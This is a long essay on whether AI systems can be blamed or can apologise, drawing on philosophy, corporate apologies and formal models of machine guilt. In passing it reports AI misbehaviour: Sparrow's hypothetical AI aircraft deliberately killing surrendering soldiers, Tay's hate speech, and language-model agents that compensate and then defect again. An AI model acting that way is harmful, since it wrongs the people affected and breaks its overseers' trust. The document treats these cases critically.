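Semler argues that moral agency doesn't require consciousness and that AI systems could in principle be moral agents. She separates *deontic* moral agents, whose acts can be wrong, from *responsible* moral agents, who can also bear responsibility for those acts. If she is right, there can be a wrong for which nobody is to blame. A machine that was only a deontic agent could do wrong but would have no standing to apologise, because it would have no blame to accept.

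Semler concludes that existing systems, including large language models, are neither kind of agent. She argues that they lack mental states, and so can't act intentionally, and that they have only minimal moral competence. By contrast, Altehenger and Menges (2024), in *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, assume that many AI systems already have states that work like beliefs and goals, and Williams and Bayne's evidence gives that assumption some support. But Altehenger and Menges add that toddlers and many animals have such states too, and that it is an open question whether anyone should blame toddlers or animals. So even if Semler is wrong about mental states, it wouldn't follow that a chatbot can be to blame for anything. It would also need to understand why the act was wrong and be able to act on that understanding.

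### Sparrow on punishment

The best-known version of the problem comes from Robert Sparrow's "Killer Robots" (2007). The Gradient's essay *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, which tries to answer Sparrow, quotes his main example. An aircraft controlled by an AI system deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have made clear that they want to surrender. Its reasons might be that guarding prisoners would cost too much or that the attack would frighten other soldiers. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks who should face it when an AI system is in control.

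The programmers don't seem to be to blame if they took reasonable care and warned the army that the system might attack the wrong targets, especially since it can make choices they neither predicted nor encouraged. The commanding officer gave orders, but the orders didn't settle which targets the system would choose. The remaining candidate for blame is the machine. Sparrow accepts that it might have goals that people could frustrate by confining or destroying it. But he argues that this would be punishment only if the machine suffered, and in a way that would horrify people if it later turned out to be innocent. Building such a machine would be self-defeating, because armies want robots so that they can avoid putting beings like that at risk.

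Sparrow holds that whoever is responsible for a wrong must also be a fit subject for punishment. A soldier who dies a minute after committing a war crime seems to be a counterexample, since he is to blame but nobody can punish him. Sparrow could reply that the soldier still deserves punishment, whereas a machine never could deserve it.

Danaher describes a *retribution gap*. He thinks people are natural retributivists, who want wrongdoers to get what they deserve. When a robot does serious harm, people will look for a culprit, but they may find that no human deserves punishment and that the robot doesn't seem to deserve it either. Danaher fears that they will then pick a scapegoat, such as a programmer who did nothing wrong.

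As a remedy, Danaher considers making commanders strictly liable, that is, liable for harm even if they were not at fault. This would give the public someone to punish, but a blameless commander who said sorry would have no wrong to apologise for, like Bovens's doctor whose patient died of an unforeseeable allergy. Danaher also allows that people may come to want to punish robots, and some evidence suggests that people hold robots partly accountable.

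The essay in The Gradient answers Sparrow by arguing that a robot could deserve blame without being able to suffer. Any robot that works among people will sometimes make moral mistakes, so its designers will want it to learn from criticism. The essay calls the mechanism for this "machine guilt". Without requiring the robot to suffer, it would represent that an act was wrong and how serious the wrong was, and use both to change how the robot evaluates its options in future.

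According to the essay, a target deserves blame when the functions of blame suit it. One function is to mark an act as wrong, and another is to get the wrongdoer to acknowledge it. A robot with machine guilt could do wrong and tell its critics that it was changing in response, so it would deserve blame within the area its designers had trained it for. The essay concedes that people couldn't strictly punish a robot that nothing harms, but they could disable or destroy it in a way that expressed condemnation, which the essay calls punishment*. If people punish each other to deter, teach, condemn or restore trust, punishment* could serve the same purposes. If they do it because they enjoy seeing wrongdoers hurt, the essay argues that they should question punishing humans too.

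This is a good reply to the claim that punishing a robot makes no sense. It works less well against the part of Sparrow's argument most relevant to apology, that enemies are owed at least that "someone should accept responsibility for their deaths". The essay's answer is that "we" accept it by building robots that respond to blame and by punishing* them when they commit serious wrongs. But then the army takes responsibility, and the robot is part of how it does so. If the dead soldiers' families wanted an apology, they would presumably want it from the army.

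The essay also discusses Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller's comparison of military robots with bridges. If engineers rightly build a bridge to withstand a 500-year storm and a 1,000-year storm destroys it, nobody is to blame. Similarly, if a robot is as safe as current technology allows and puts civilians at less risk than human soldiers would, some deaths will be nobody's fault. The essay accepts this for present and near-future weapons but not for robots that make moral choices, since good training wouldn't excuse a human soldier who committed a war crime. Even where the comparison holds, it depends on the engineers having done their job, so when an AI system does harm, somebody has to check whether they did before anyone can say that no apology is due.

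### Blaming and forgiving a machine

Altehenger and Menges ask what blame is for, setting aside what a machine deserves. Their first premise is that blaming people does several valuable things. Their second is that if blaming a new kind of target would still do enough of these things, people have a *pro tanto* reason to blame it, meaning a real reason that others may outweigh. They then examine which of these functions blame would still serve if the target were an AI system.

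They drop retribution at once. They see nothing good in itself about harming the guilty, and they doubt that blame could harm an AI system anyway. Blame can also change behaviour, if engineers adjust the system in response to complaints or it learns from them directly. They even suggest that machines might do better than people here, because a machine that has learned its lesson won't suffer from weakness of will. (That looks optimistic now that researchers have watched language-model agents pay compensation and then defect again.)

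The remaining functions of blame depend less on its target. Altehenger and Menges imagine a self-driving car that prioritises getting its passengers home quickly over pedestrians' safety. By blaming the car, people can start a conversation with one another about how cars ought to behave, protest that pedestrians matter, and signal that they care. The car doesn't need to understand any of this. People blame long-dead slaveholders for much the same reasons.

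Blame also lets people adjust their relationships. An example comes from Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *The Remains of the Day*, whose narrator, the butler Stevens, takes great pride in his staff plans. If he became careless about them, his employer might give the job to someone else. If an AI system did the planning but began to neglect it to look for bargains online, the household would stop relying on the system. Altehenger and Menges count both responses as blame. The second is similar to how people treat an unreliable appliance, although an appliance, unlike the AI system, doesn't set priorities.

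They conclude that there is a pro tanto reason to blame AI systems, and they leave open whether any AI system could be blameworthy. It is normally unfair to blame someone who isn't blameworthy, because blame hurts, but this objection doesn't apply if blame doesn't hurt a machine. They accept that blaming the machine may let the real culprit escape blame, and reply that the reason to blame the machine can then be outweighed. They add that sometimes there is no other culprit, and that sometimes a bystander needs to show solidarity with a victim immediately, when the culprit isn't there.

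All this can be true even if a machine has no standing to apologise. The functions that apply best to machines also apply to the dead, who can't apologise. Altehenger and Menges describe a fuller conversation in which the wrongdoer explains what he did and asks for forgiveness. In 2024 they doubted that any AI system could take part in one, mainly because the systems couldn't explain how they reached their decisions.

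Michael Nagenborg, a researcher at the University of Twente, asks readers whether they could forgive a self-driving car that had killed someone they love, according to the Harvard site Science in the News. Pieuvre, a Canadian news site, quotes him as saying that he could imagine forgiving a human driver but that forgiving a machine seems harder. His study is philosophical and doesn't test how bereaved people react. He uses the difficulty of forgiving a machine to examine how people relate to robots that seem to be more than machines.

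A mourner may be unable to forgive for at least two reasons. Her resentment may be too strong, as it might be towards a drunk driver. Or, with a self-driving car, she may find no one to resent, and so have no resentment to let go of. If that is why she can't forgive the car, a better apology from it wouldn't help. She could still resent the company that put the car on the road, and could either forgive the company or not.

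### How a company apologises

Companies apologise too, although a company has no feelings apart from those of the people in it. LeBar (2019), in *Corporations, Moral Agency, and Reactive Attitudes*, examines the case of Mitsubishi, which made several hundred American prisoners of war work in its Osarizawa copper mine in 1944 and 1945. The prisoners were allowed two hours of heat a day, and many died of pneumonia. In 2009 the Japanese ambassador to the United States offered a general apology to "many people, including prisoners of wars". Many of the former prisoners, including James Murphy, had gathered to hear it, and they turned their backs and left.

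In July 2015 Murphy, by then barely fit to travel, met seven Mitsubishi executives privately in Los Angeles. They apologised for specific things, including the lack of food, water, medical treatment and sanitation, then stood, faced him and bowed from the waist. "I wasn't expecting so much feeling to be put into it," Murphy said.

LeBar finds this puzzling because the wrong was Mitsubishi's, and the executives had joined the company long afterwards. Without further explanation, they were seven people expressing guilt for something they hadn't done. He borrows an explanation from the philosopher Peter French. A company has rules about who may act for it, and under those rules what a person does in a certain role counts as the company's act. LeBar suggests that feelings can work the same way, so that the executives' remorse counted as Mitsubishi's because the company had authorised them to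 express it.

LeBar rejects Gunnar Björnsson and Kendy Hess's simpler proposal that a company can have guilt in a purely functional sense. He argues that Murphy needed to face living people who felt the wrong from his side. The case gives this some support, but less than LeBar claims, because the two apologies differed in several other ways. The second came from the company that had run the mine, said exactly what the company had done, and was addressed to one of the men it had wronged. By Smith's standards, those differences alone would make it a much better apology. And the Nottingham study showed that a victim's satisfaction is a poor measure of what an apology contains.

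Cohen (2024), in *Rights and Duties of Apology*, gives a more recent example. At a US congressional committee hearing in June 2024, Boeing's chief executive, David Calhoun, turned to face relatives of people killed in crashes of the company's aircraft and apologised on Boeing's behalf. Cohen holds that a company acts only through its members, so Calhoun's statement was Boeing's apology, and his apparent remorse was at least part of Boeing's. He adds that Boeing could be shown not to be remorseful if, for example, Calhoun secretly delighted in the deaths, a majority of shareholders didn't care about safety, or factory workers bet on the next death toll.

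These cases suggest that an apology can be a company's own even though the company has no mind apart from its members. An AI system differs from a company, which is made up of people who can feel remorse and has rules for choosing which of them will speak, because a language model has no members. Engineers might be ashamed of something their model did, but if they said so publicly, their company would have authorised them, and the apology would be the company's. LeBar considers the android Data from *Star Trek*, who seems to have the right sort of empathy. He grants that such a being is conceivable but says that nobody yet has a clear enough idea of it to settle the matter.

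A company also lasts and owns things. Mitsubishi still existed to apologise seventy years later, and it could have paid compensation. Christian List, whom Altehenger and Menges discuss, proposes that assets, guarantees or insurance might back an AI system so that it or its legal representatives could pay for the harm it does. That would help victims a good deal. The system could also then compensate people without anyone admitting a wrong, as Albie does when he pays for the book.

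The corporate cases show that people can have standing to deliver an apology for a wrong they did not commit. The Mitsubishi executives had done nothing to Murphy themselves, but they could deliver the apology he was due because the company that owed it had sent them.

### May people make robots apologise?

Kureha assumes that robots can't yet be responsible for what they do, and asks whether their designers and operators may make them apologise anyway. The objection is that an apology accepts blame, so if a robot apologises and no human does, people will tend to put some of the blame on the robot, and the responsibility of the developers, the operators and their company will be harder to see.

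In 2016 Microsoft's chatbot Tay spread hate speech after a malicious user encouraged it. Microsoft apologised and admitted that it hadn't tested Tay well enough against such abuse. If Tay had apologised instead, the public might have blamed Tay, and Microsoft would have been under less pressure to say what it had neglected. Kureha adds a case from Jason Borenstein and colleagues, in which a robot accidentally injures a child in its care, apologises and promises to improve. The child may trust the robot again even though nothing about it has changed. Kureha also suggests that frequent robot apologies might eventually make people value human apologies less.

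A reviewer suggested to Kureha that a robot could report the error to its developers when it apologised. Kureha answers that the listener can't tell whether anyone will correct the error, and that nobody has promised to. The company could perhaps solve this by promising a correction and telling the user when it was done, but then the company, rather than the robot, would be making the commitment.

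Kureha also considers the reply that users know a robot's apology is make-believe, a view Mallory holds about chatbots in general. He doubts that this reply works for blame. Psychological studies suggest that people resist the idea that robots have feelings but are more willing to credit them with self-control and other abilities connected with responsibility. People could therefore believe that a robot is really guilty while treating its sorrow as fiction. Kureha adds that even if users treated the whole exchange as fiction, fiction can affect how people behave, and robots, unlike characters in a film, act in the real world.

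Kureha thinks the objection doesn't cover every case, for two other reasons. The first is that some faults are trivial. When Erica, an android from the roboticist Hiroshi Ishiguro's laboratory, fails to recognise what someone has said, it apologises and asks the person to repeat it. Nobody who built or runs Erica has done anything that calls for regret, and the user loses only a few seconds. The second is that people often apologise for things that aren't their fault. The Japanese ski jumper Sara Takanashi apologised after officials disqualified her at the Beijing Olympics because of her suit, and some agencies hire out people to apologise for what their clients did. He thinks it is unfair to require that robots be at fault before they can apologise, since nobody requires this of humans.

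He concludes that whether people may make a robot apologise depends on how serious a wrong the people behind it have done, and on how far users will believe that the robot is to blame. He would allow Erica's apology but not one from Tay, and notes that there may be special reasons to avoid robot apologies to young children.

The argument about fairness is the weakest part of Kureha's case. Apology agencies show that some people tolerate hired apologies, but perhaps they shouldn't. Kureha recognises this problem, and in his last section he asks whether robots should copy such customs at all. He proposes building a robot that declines to apologise for trivial things, to make people question why they expect an apology.

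Erica's designers wanted the robot and the user to share the blame when a conversation broke down. Erica apologises first, and if it still can't make out the words, it may ask the user to speak more clearly, which prompts the user to accept some responsibility. This is harmless in a laboratory chat and may keep the conversation going. But if a benefits office used the same technique on people whose claims its software kept misreading, it would be shifting its own fault onto them.

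### Who should apologise

On present evidence, an AI system shouldn't apologise as the party to blame for anything serious. Semler, Kureha, and Magnus and colleagues disagree about a good deal, but all doubt that today's systems can bear responsibility. A system can still say "Sorry, I didn't catch that", because misplaced blame does little harm there. The general argument could change if a system understood the wrong it had done and could act on that understanding. Even then, its maker might also be to blame, just as Mitsubishi's guilt doesn't clear the guards and managers who ran the mine.

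The maker should apologise when the fault lies in how it built, tested or described the system. Microsoft's apology for Tay is the example to follow. When hundreds of engineers have worked on a large system, it may be impossible to say which of them made the mistake. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. Kureha argues that the organisation should then accept responsibility as a whole. Coeckelbergh and Loh (2020), in *Transformations of Responsibility in the Age of Automation*, similarly regard responsibility as a tool for making sense of situations where it is unclear how many people are involved. An organisation can apologise before it knows who did what, provided that it goes on to find out.

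The operator, meaning whoever puts the system to use, should apologise for faults in that use. If a hospital lets a system set drug doses after the maker has warned against it, the hospital has wronged the patient and owes the apology, not the maker. Often the maker and the operator are both at fault. Each should then apologise for its own part, because a joint statement makes it easy for each to leave the worst of the blame to the other.

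The system might also deliver an apology on behalf of its maker or operator. The bank's recording already does this in a small way, since the "we" in "We apologize for the delay" is the bank. A chatbot could do it much better by telling the customer that the company gave her a wrong answer, that the company is sorry, and that she can claim her $130 back through a particular form. Kureha mentions another reason to use a chatbot, which is that answering complaints exhausts the people who do it for a living. For the apology to be the company's, though, the company would have to authorise it in advance and honour whatever it promised, much as Mitsubishi stood behind its executives. A chatbot that improvised an apology would have no authority to speak for the company.

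Delegation also suits small wrongs better than large ones. Kureha describes an episode of a Japanese comic in which the hero, Ryotsu, sells reception robots that malfunction and start laughing at people. He calls a press conference and has a "Sorry Robot" apologise in his place, arguing that human apologies are mostly theatre. The public is furious, and a colleague tells him that the apology wasn't at all sincere. Ryotsu could have apologised himself and used the Sorry Robot to tell customers how to return the reception robots.

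## Guilt and apology in formal models and prototypes

The essay in The Gradient proposed a mechanism called machine guilt, which would record that an act was wrong and change how a robot weighs its options afterwards. Computer scientists have built several simple versions. Some are players in a mathematical game, one controls the weapons of a simulated military aircraft, and one apologises for running over a simulated cat's tail.

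### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The game is the Prisoner's Dilemma, which researchers in many fields use to study why selfish individuals help each other. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Pereira, Lenaerts and colleagues use the following points, among others, in *Evolutionary Game Theory Modelling of Guilt*.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
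| Player cooperates | 1 | −1 |
| Player defects | 2 | 0 |

A player who cooperates loses one point and gives the partner two. Each player therefore scores one point more by defecting, whatever the partner does. If both defect for this reason, they get nothing, though each could have had a point if both had cooperated.

Game theorists call the four payoffs the temptation to defect (T, here 2), the reward for mutual cooperation (R, here 1), the punishment for mutual defection (P, here 0) and the sucker's payoff (S, here −1). Other numbers produce the same dilemma as long as T > R > P > S.

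Players who meet only once have no selfish reason to cooperate. Pereira and colleagues have each pair play ten rounds, so two players who get cooperation going early can earn far more than two who defect throughout. (They also require that 2R be greater than T + S, because otherwise a pair could do better by taking turns to exploit each other.)

### Guilt as a counter

In their model, each agent has a counter, g, which starts at zero and goes up by one whenever the agent does something it classes as wrong, which in this game means defecting. Each agent also has a threshold, G. When the counter reaches G, the agent can relieve its guilt by paying a cost, γ (gamma), which lowers the counter by one.

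The points the agent gives up represent a sincere apology or, where no apology is possible, self-punishment. Its partner doesn't gain any points, so the sacrifice doesn't make amends.

An agent with a threshold of three can defect twice without incurring a guilt penalty, and an agent with an infinite threshold never incurs one. Pereira and colleagues focus on agents with an infinite threshold and agents with a threshold of zero, which incur the penalty as soon as they do wrong. They report that their results also hold for thresholds in between.

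Four strategies matter most in the model. Pereira and colleagues give them codes, such as DGC for the last, but plain names are easier to follow.

- A *cooperator* cooperates in every round.
- A *defector* defects in every round and never has any guilt.
- A *repeat offender* also defects in every round, but has guilt and pays for it.
- A *reformer* defects in the first round, pays for its guilt and cooperates from then on.

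The reformer is an unusual model of guilt because it begins every relationship by doing wrong. In an earlier model that Pereira and colleagues discuss, guilt-prone agents defect only in response to someone else's defection. In another model, by Benoit Gaudou, Emiliano Lorini and Eunate Mayor, agents take their aversion to guilt into account before they act, so guilt can prevent a wrong as well as follow one.

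Pereira and colleagues compare two kinds of guilt. An agent with unconditional guilt gives up some of its payoff after any defection. An agent with conditional guilt does so only if its partner cooperated, or defected and then also showed guilt. The two kinds of agent act differently when a reformer meets a defector.

Suppose that an agent must give up two points to relieve its guilt. In the first round both agents defect and score nothing, and the unconditional reformer then gives up two points, which takes it to −2. In each later round it cooperates and loses one point while the defector gains two. The scores are −4 and 4 after three rounds, and −11 and 18 after ten. A conditional reformer would have noticed after the first round that the defector had given up no points. It would then have given up none itself and kept defecting, and both would have finished on zero.

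The table gives the scores for this and other pairs, with the guilt payments included. Where only "reformer" is listed, both kinds of guilt give the same result.

| Pair | Round 1 | Each later round | Total after 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional reformer, defector | −2, 0 | −1, 2 | −11, 18 |
| Conditional reformer, defector | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Reformer, reformer | −2, −2 | 1, 1 | 7, 7 |
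| Reformer, cooperator | 0, −1 | 1, 1 | 9, 8 |
| Reformer, repeat offender | −2, −2 | −1, 0 | −11, −2 |
| Repeat offender, repeat offender | −2, −2 | −2, −2 | −20, −20 |

### When guilt spreads

Evolutionary game theory studies which strategies become common when agents tend to copy others that score better. A quick way to compare two strategies is to imagine a large population split equally between them, so that each agent meets another agent using the same strategy half the time.

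With unconditional guilt, a reformer in such a population gets 7 points from another reformer and −11 from a defector, for a total of −4 if it meets one of each. A defector gets 18 from a reformer and 0 from another defector, for a total of 18, so agents copy the defectors and guilt disappears. With conditional guilt, a reformer gets 7 from another reformer and 0 from a defector, while a defector gets 0 from either, so agents copy the reformers. Pereira and colleagues found the same pattern when they calculated the long-run mix of strategies in a population of 100. Defectors always dominated when guilt was unconditional, while reformers with conditional guilt became the most common type when the number of points lost to guilt was in a middle range.

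The guilt penalty has to be large enough to deter repeat offenders, which take the penalty for each defection but keep defecting. Even a conditional reformer treats a partner that takes the penalty as one that has guilt, so a repeat offender can exploit it in all nine rounds after the first. The penalty is the repeat offender's only disadvantage. At half a point per defection, a repeat offender would earn 13 points against a reformer and lose only 5 against its own kind, which is much better than a reformer would do. At two points per defection, it no longer has an advantage. The penalty can't be too large either, because two reformers have only nine rounds of cooperation in which to earn it back. For these payoffs, it has to be between 1 and 9 points.

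Within that range, a lower cost is often safer, because reformers also compete with cooperators. At a cost of two points, a reformer gets a total of 16 points from playing one reformer and one cooperator, while a cooperator gets 18 from the same two partners. Agents therefore start to copy the cooperators, which have no defence against defectors. A population can lose guilt because its members no longer need it, and then stop cooperating when a defector appears.

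These results are about which habits survive, so they don't show that conditional guilt is morally right. By ordinary standards, a man who lies to a liar may still owe him an apology. Maimonides doesn't tell the penitent to check first whether the person he wronged is sorry for anything. Conditional guilt is more like being willing to apologise if the other person does. That may be a sensible way to settle a quarrel, but it is a poor way to judge one's own conduct.

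### Guilt among neighbours

In the original model, any agent can meet any other and can find out whether a partner has guilt without losing any payoff. *Co-evolution of Social and Non-Social Guilt* (Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han, 2023) changes both assumptions. Its conditional agents incur a "social cost" for observing a partner's guilt and signalling their own, and they compete with unconditional agents in the same population.

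With the payoffs above, conditional reformers compete successfully with defectors if the guilt cost plus eleven times the social cost is less than 9. If the guilt cost is 2, the social cost must be below about 0.64. The factor of eleven seems to arise because a conditional reformer incurs the social cost once with a partner like itself, but in all ten rounds with an unrepentant one.

The social cost also creates a cycle. When all agents are conditional reformers, they all repent, so an agent that stops checking avoids this cost and loses nothing. Unconditional reformers therefore take over, defectors exploit them, and conditional reformers then displace the defectors.

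Much depends on who meets whom. Cimpeanu and colleagues compared three arrangements:

- In a population of 100 where everyone meets everyone, unconditional guilt died out. Conditional guilt did best when relieving it cost about as much as cooperating, and only if the social cost was small.
- On a square grid of 900 agents, each with four neighbours, conditional reformers dominated for guilt costs between roughly 1 and 8, provided that the social cost was 0 or 0.1. Some unconditional reformers also survived when checking was more expensive.
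- In networks of 1,000 agents where a few have a great many connections, unconditional guilt became common once cooperation was worth four points to the partner instead of two.

Each simulation on the grid and the networks ran for a million steps, and the results were averaged over the last 100,000. At each step, an agent compared its score with a random neighbour's. It had about a 73 per cent chance of copying a neighbour one point ahead and a 27 per cent chance of copying one a point behind.

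Guilt-prone agents do better on a grid because they form clusters. An agent in the middle of a cluster deals mostly with others that reform, and a defector can exploit only those at the edge. But clusters also protect cooperators without guilt, which dominated the grid over a wide range of costs when cooperation was worth four points. The cooperation in these populations therefore comes partly from guilt and partly from the arrangement of neighbours.

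Science News' *Can AI ‘feel’ guilt?*, a report on the journal version of this work, points out that the simulations show only whether guilt can survive and spread, not how it first arises. In the runs on the grid and the networks, each agent started with one of six strategies chosen at random. Four of the six involve guilt, so about two thirds of the agents had it at the start. Guilt would be much less likely to survive and spread if it started in a single agent among hundreds of defectors.

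The philosopher Sarita Rosenstock, who has modelled guilt herself, told Science News that a single study of this kind involves too many assumptions to support strong conclusions, but helps to map where guilt could and could not last. She also wondered what, apart from real money, would count as a verifiable cost for an AI system. She said that for a present-day chatbot, "it's basically free for it to say I'm sorry."

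Agents in the model can't fake guilt, because they show it by giving up points that others can see. A chatbot's apology is more like that of a repeat offender who gives up no points. In the hand calculation, repeat offenders do well when showing guilt means giving up only a few points.

Han (2022), in *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory*, suggests that engineers may one day build guilt into artificial agents to bring their behaviour closer to what people expect. An engineer who controls all the agents in a system can program them to cooperate, so she has little need for guilt. It would be more useful where competing companies build the agents and can't inspect each other's code. But each company would then also have a reason to build an agent that defects, and somebody would have to check that the agents' guilt carried a real penalty.

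### Apologies with a price

Before they modelled guilt directly, Han, Pereira and others studied apology. Pereira's *Software sans Emotions but with Ethical Discernment* describes a version of the repeated game in which players can make mistakes and pay to apologise for them. Unlike in the guilt model, the partner benefits from the payment. Apology resolved conflicts only when it was "sincere, i.e. costly enough". Players seldom apologised without a prior agreement, especially when cooperating was costly, and those with an agreement tended to use much costlier apologies. A costly apology helped them tell honest partners from those who had agreed without meaning to cooperate.

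Making an agreement also costs something. Pereira's example is that a lawyer's fee is worth paying when buying a house together, but not when sharing a cake. When the stakes justified the expense, agreements with a high enough penalty for breaking them led to more cooperation than just punishing people afterwards. They worked better still when both partners shared the cost of setting them up.

Defining sincerity by cost is more useful in a game, where points are worth the same to everyone, than outside one, where, as Smith noted, a rich offender can pay a lot without much contrition. A penalty agreed in advance can also work like a price, in which case paying it isn't an apology, just as Albie's payment for Annie's book wasn't.

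### A guilt variable for an armed robot

Ronald Arkin's laboratory at Georgia Tech used guilt for a more practical purpose. In *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, Arkin, Ulam and Wagner describe software for a military robot that can fire without human approval for each shot. One component, the ethical governor, checks every attack in advance against rules drawn from the laws of war. In one simulation, an unmanned aircraft finds enemy soldiers at a funeral, and the governor blocks the attack because a cemetery counts as protected cultural property.

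A second component, the ethical adaptor, deals with attacks that go wrong. Arkin and Patrick Ulam first presented it in 2009. It keeps a single number that represents guilt. Criticism from an operator or other friendly personnel can raise the number. After firing, the robot also compares the actual harm to civilians, friendly troops and civilian property with the harm it predicted, and raises the number if the actual harm exceeds the prediction by more than a set margin.

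The formula comes from a psychological model by Dirk Smits and Paul De Boeck, who used it to estimate how likely a person is to feel guilty in a given situation. Arkin and colleagues use it to set the amount of guilt instead:

guilt added = a × (β − θ)

Here β is how much guilt the situation calls for, θ is a threshold set for the robot before the mission, and *a* is a number between 0 and 1 that gets smaller as the mission becomes more important. The software finds β by multiplying each kind of harm by a weight and adding up the results, along with any input from the operator.

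| Harm | Weight |
|---|---|
| Each friendly casualty | Infinite |
| Each civilian casualty | 1 |
| Civilian casualties beyond what the target justified | 50 |
| Damage to civilian buildings beyond what the target justified | 25 |

The robot's weapons are classed by destructiveness, and each class has its own guilt limit. When guilt passes the limit for a class, the robot loses those weapons for the rest of the mission. The most destructive weapons have the lowest limits, so the robot loses them first. At maximum guilt it can't fire at all, though it can still do reconnaissance. Guilt never falls during a mission. An operator can override the restriction, but only by explicitly taking responsibility and accepting an outside review.

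In the simulated test that Arkin and colleagues describe in most detail, a robot helicopter carries guided bombs, missiles and a chain gun. It bombs an enemy unit and expects no harm to civilians. Troops on the ground then report two civilians dead, and the robot detects that a nearby building is badly damaged. The mission is of medium importance, so *a* is 0.75, and the calculation is

0.75 × (2 × 1 + 1 × 50 + 1 × 25) = 57.75

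out of a maximum of 100. (The robot's threshold and the operator's input don't appear in the sum and are presumably zero.) The bombs are now off limits. The helicopter attacks its next target with missiles, kills more civilians than it predicted, reaches the maximum and loses the use of all its weapons.

In the test, the mechanism did what its designers intended. Arkin and colleagues present it as a proof of concept and say that they chose the weights arbitrarily, so the value of one point for a civilian death means little. The form of the rule matters more, because it makes guilt depend on the importance of the mission. The same two deaths would have produced 38.5 points of guilt if the mission had been of high importance and 77 if it had been of low importance. A bereaved family would be unlikely to think that the target's importance halved the wrong done to them.

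The self-check also responds to outcomes the system did not predict. Its designers meant guilt to arise only from unintended effects, because the governor is supposed to prevent intended wrongs. But if the governor failed, and the aircraft in Sparrow's example bombed surrendering soldiers after correctly predicting how many would die, the self-check would record nothing. The system's guilt would rise only if a human criticised it. This part of the adaptor would therefore register accidental killings but not deliberate ones, which people usually consider worse.

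Arkin and colleagues say that guilt, unlike shame, attaches to a particular act and gives the agent a chance to do better. But the adaptor keeps a running total, and a total of 60 doesn't show which attack went wrong or why. They planned a review after each mission that could turn the causes of guilt into new rules for the governor. That would be much closer to learning from a mistake, but they hadn't built it when they wrote about it.

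The adaptor also makes its robot behave better by removing the opportunity to behave badly. Staying out of trouble in prison reveals little about the character of Smith's offender, and a helicopter's good behaviour with its weapons switched off reveals even less. This needn't worry the designers, who argue that a robot that can stop using its weapons when things go wrong is better than one that can't. That is true whatever the number in the robot's memory represents, and in a footnote they deny that it has any inner sense of guilt.

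They were less careful about compassion. They had no good model of it, but argued that a robot that strictly obeys the laws of war shows compassion because lawmakers wrote it into those laws. That compassion is more accurately credited to the lawmakers. In *Moral Emotions for Robots*, Arkin hoped to add remorse, sympathy and real models of compassion later, for robots that look after children and elderly people.

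### The robot, the table and the cat

The game players and the helicopter say nothing to the people they have harmed. Harland, Dazeley and colleagues (2023), in *AI apology*, built an agent that apologises, and they describe it as the first to work out for itself when it should. Under their method, Act-Assess-Apologise, the agent acts, watches how the user reacts, and apologises if the user is upset and its own action seems to be the cause.

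The test took place in a simulated living room divided into squares, where a robot had to collect some rubbish and return to its starting place. Harland and colleagues laid out two versions of the room so that the robot couldn't do this without either pushing a table out of position or running over a cat's tail. They needed this conflict because a robot that could please everyone would have nothing to apologise for.

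They trained the robot over 4,000 runs by reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and learns which ones lead to higher rewards. The robot earned 50 points for finishing the job and lost one for every step. It also lost 50 points for moving the table and 50 for hurting the cat. These penalties were counted separately from the job, so the robot could learn different routes for different priorities.

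Each aim has a threshold that sets its priority. If the threshold for the cat is 0, the robot looks for a route that avoids the cat before it tries to improve its score on anything else. If the threshold is −50, even the worst outcome for the cat meets it, so the cat no longer affects the robot's choice of route. The robot changes its priorities by changing these thresholds.

After training, the researchers froze what the robot had learned and introduced four simulated users, who cared about the table, the cat, both or neither. When a user became upset, the robot checked whether the table had just moved or the cat had just been in its way. If so, it took the blame and apologised using a template that acknowledged the upset, said what the robot had done to cause it, and said what it would now try to avoid. The robot then raised the threshold for that aim. If it had already raised the threshold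 after an earlier complaint, it said instead that it couldn't improve any further.

The next table shows how many apologies each user received and how often the robot got them right, according to Harland and colleagues.

| Room | User minds about | Apologies | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Table | 345 | 94% |
| A | Cat | 86 | 9% |
| A | Both | 345 | 40% |
| B | Table | 12 | 24% |
| B | Cat | 78 | 99% |
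| B | Both | 800 | 99% |

The two lowest figures understate the accuracy of the robot's apologies, because each is an average over eight starting settings that counts those in which the robot never needed to apologise as zero per cent. In room B, the user who minded about the table got apologies under only two settings, with accuracies of 100 and 90 per cent. In room A, the accuracy for the user who minded about the cat was still under 20 per cent, even when the settings that needed no apology are excluded. Harland and colleagues think the cause was probably the robot's more erratic behaviour in that room.

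Apologising did not always lead to improvement. For users who minded about one thing, the robot's conduct improved by a statistically significant amount. In room B it usually went from running over the cat's tail every time to never doing so, and it still finished most of its rounds. For the user who minded about both, it ran over the cat's tail in all ten test runs, under every starting setting and in nearly every trial, and apologised each time. It made 800 apologies, almost all for the right thing, but did not improve. Since it had already put the cat on its list of priorities, it must have admitted in most of these apologies that it couldn't do better. The robot was in much the same position as Marks's housemate, who kept stepping on his foot, though it didn't promise anything it couldn't deliver.

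The robot sometimes kept its word but failed to finish its job. In room A, with half of the starting settings, it avoided harming the table 70 to 90 percentage points more often after it apologised, but finished the job 70 points less often. It had never learned the longer route that would have spared the table, so it often used up its time on pointless moves. Harland and colleagues regard giving up the job as desirable when the harm at stake is serious, but few people would want a cleaning robot to stop working to protect a table.

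The simulated users also made the robot's task easy, because it could see their mood perfectly and they never complained about anything that hadn't happened. A real user might be upset about a phone call just as the robot bumped the table. Harland and colleagues suggest that the robot could ask whether an apology was called for, and could note the times when the table moved and nobody minded. *AI Apology* (2024), a review of later work, still describes the field as in its infancy.

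### Ethics without emotion

Pereira thinks software can make moral distinctions without having emotions. He relies on functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain part in producing behaviour, whatever it is made of. On this view, the same mental state could occur in a brain or a machine, just as the same program can run on very different computers. An "emotion" in his software is a rule of thumb that affects how an agent plays, such as apologising after a defection. He says it isn't an emotion as people know it. He has also used logic programs to work on how a single agent can reason about what is permissible, including by considering what would have happened if the agent had acted otherwise.

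One objection is that these systems have guilt only because their designers called it that. If Arkin renamed his variable "temperature", the helicopter would lose its bombs at the same moment. A functionalist could reply that renaming proves nothing, since people would still feel guilty if a neuroscientist relabelled the parts of their brains. This seems right, but if guilt is defined by what it does, as the functionalist holds, then a machine has guilt only if something in it does all or most of what guilt does.

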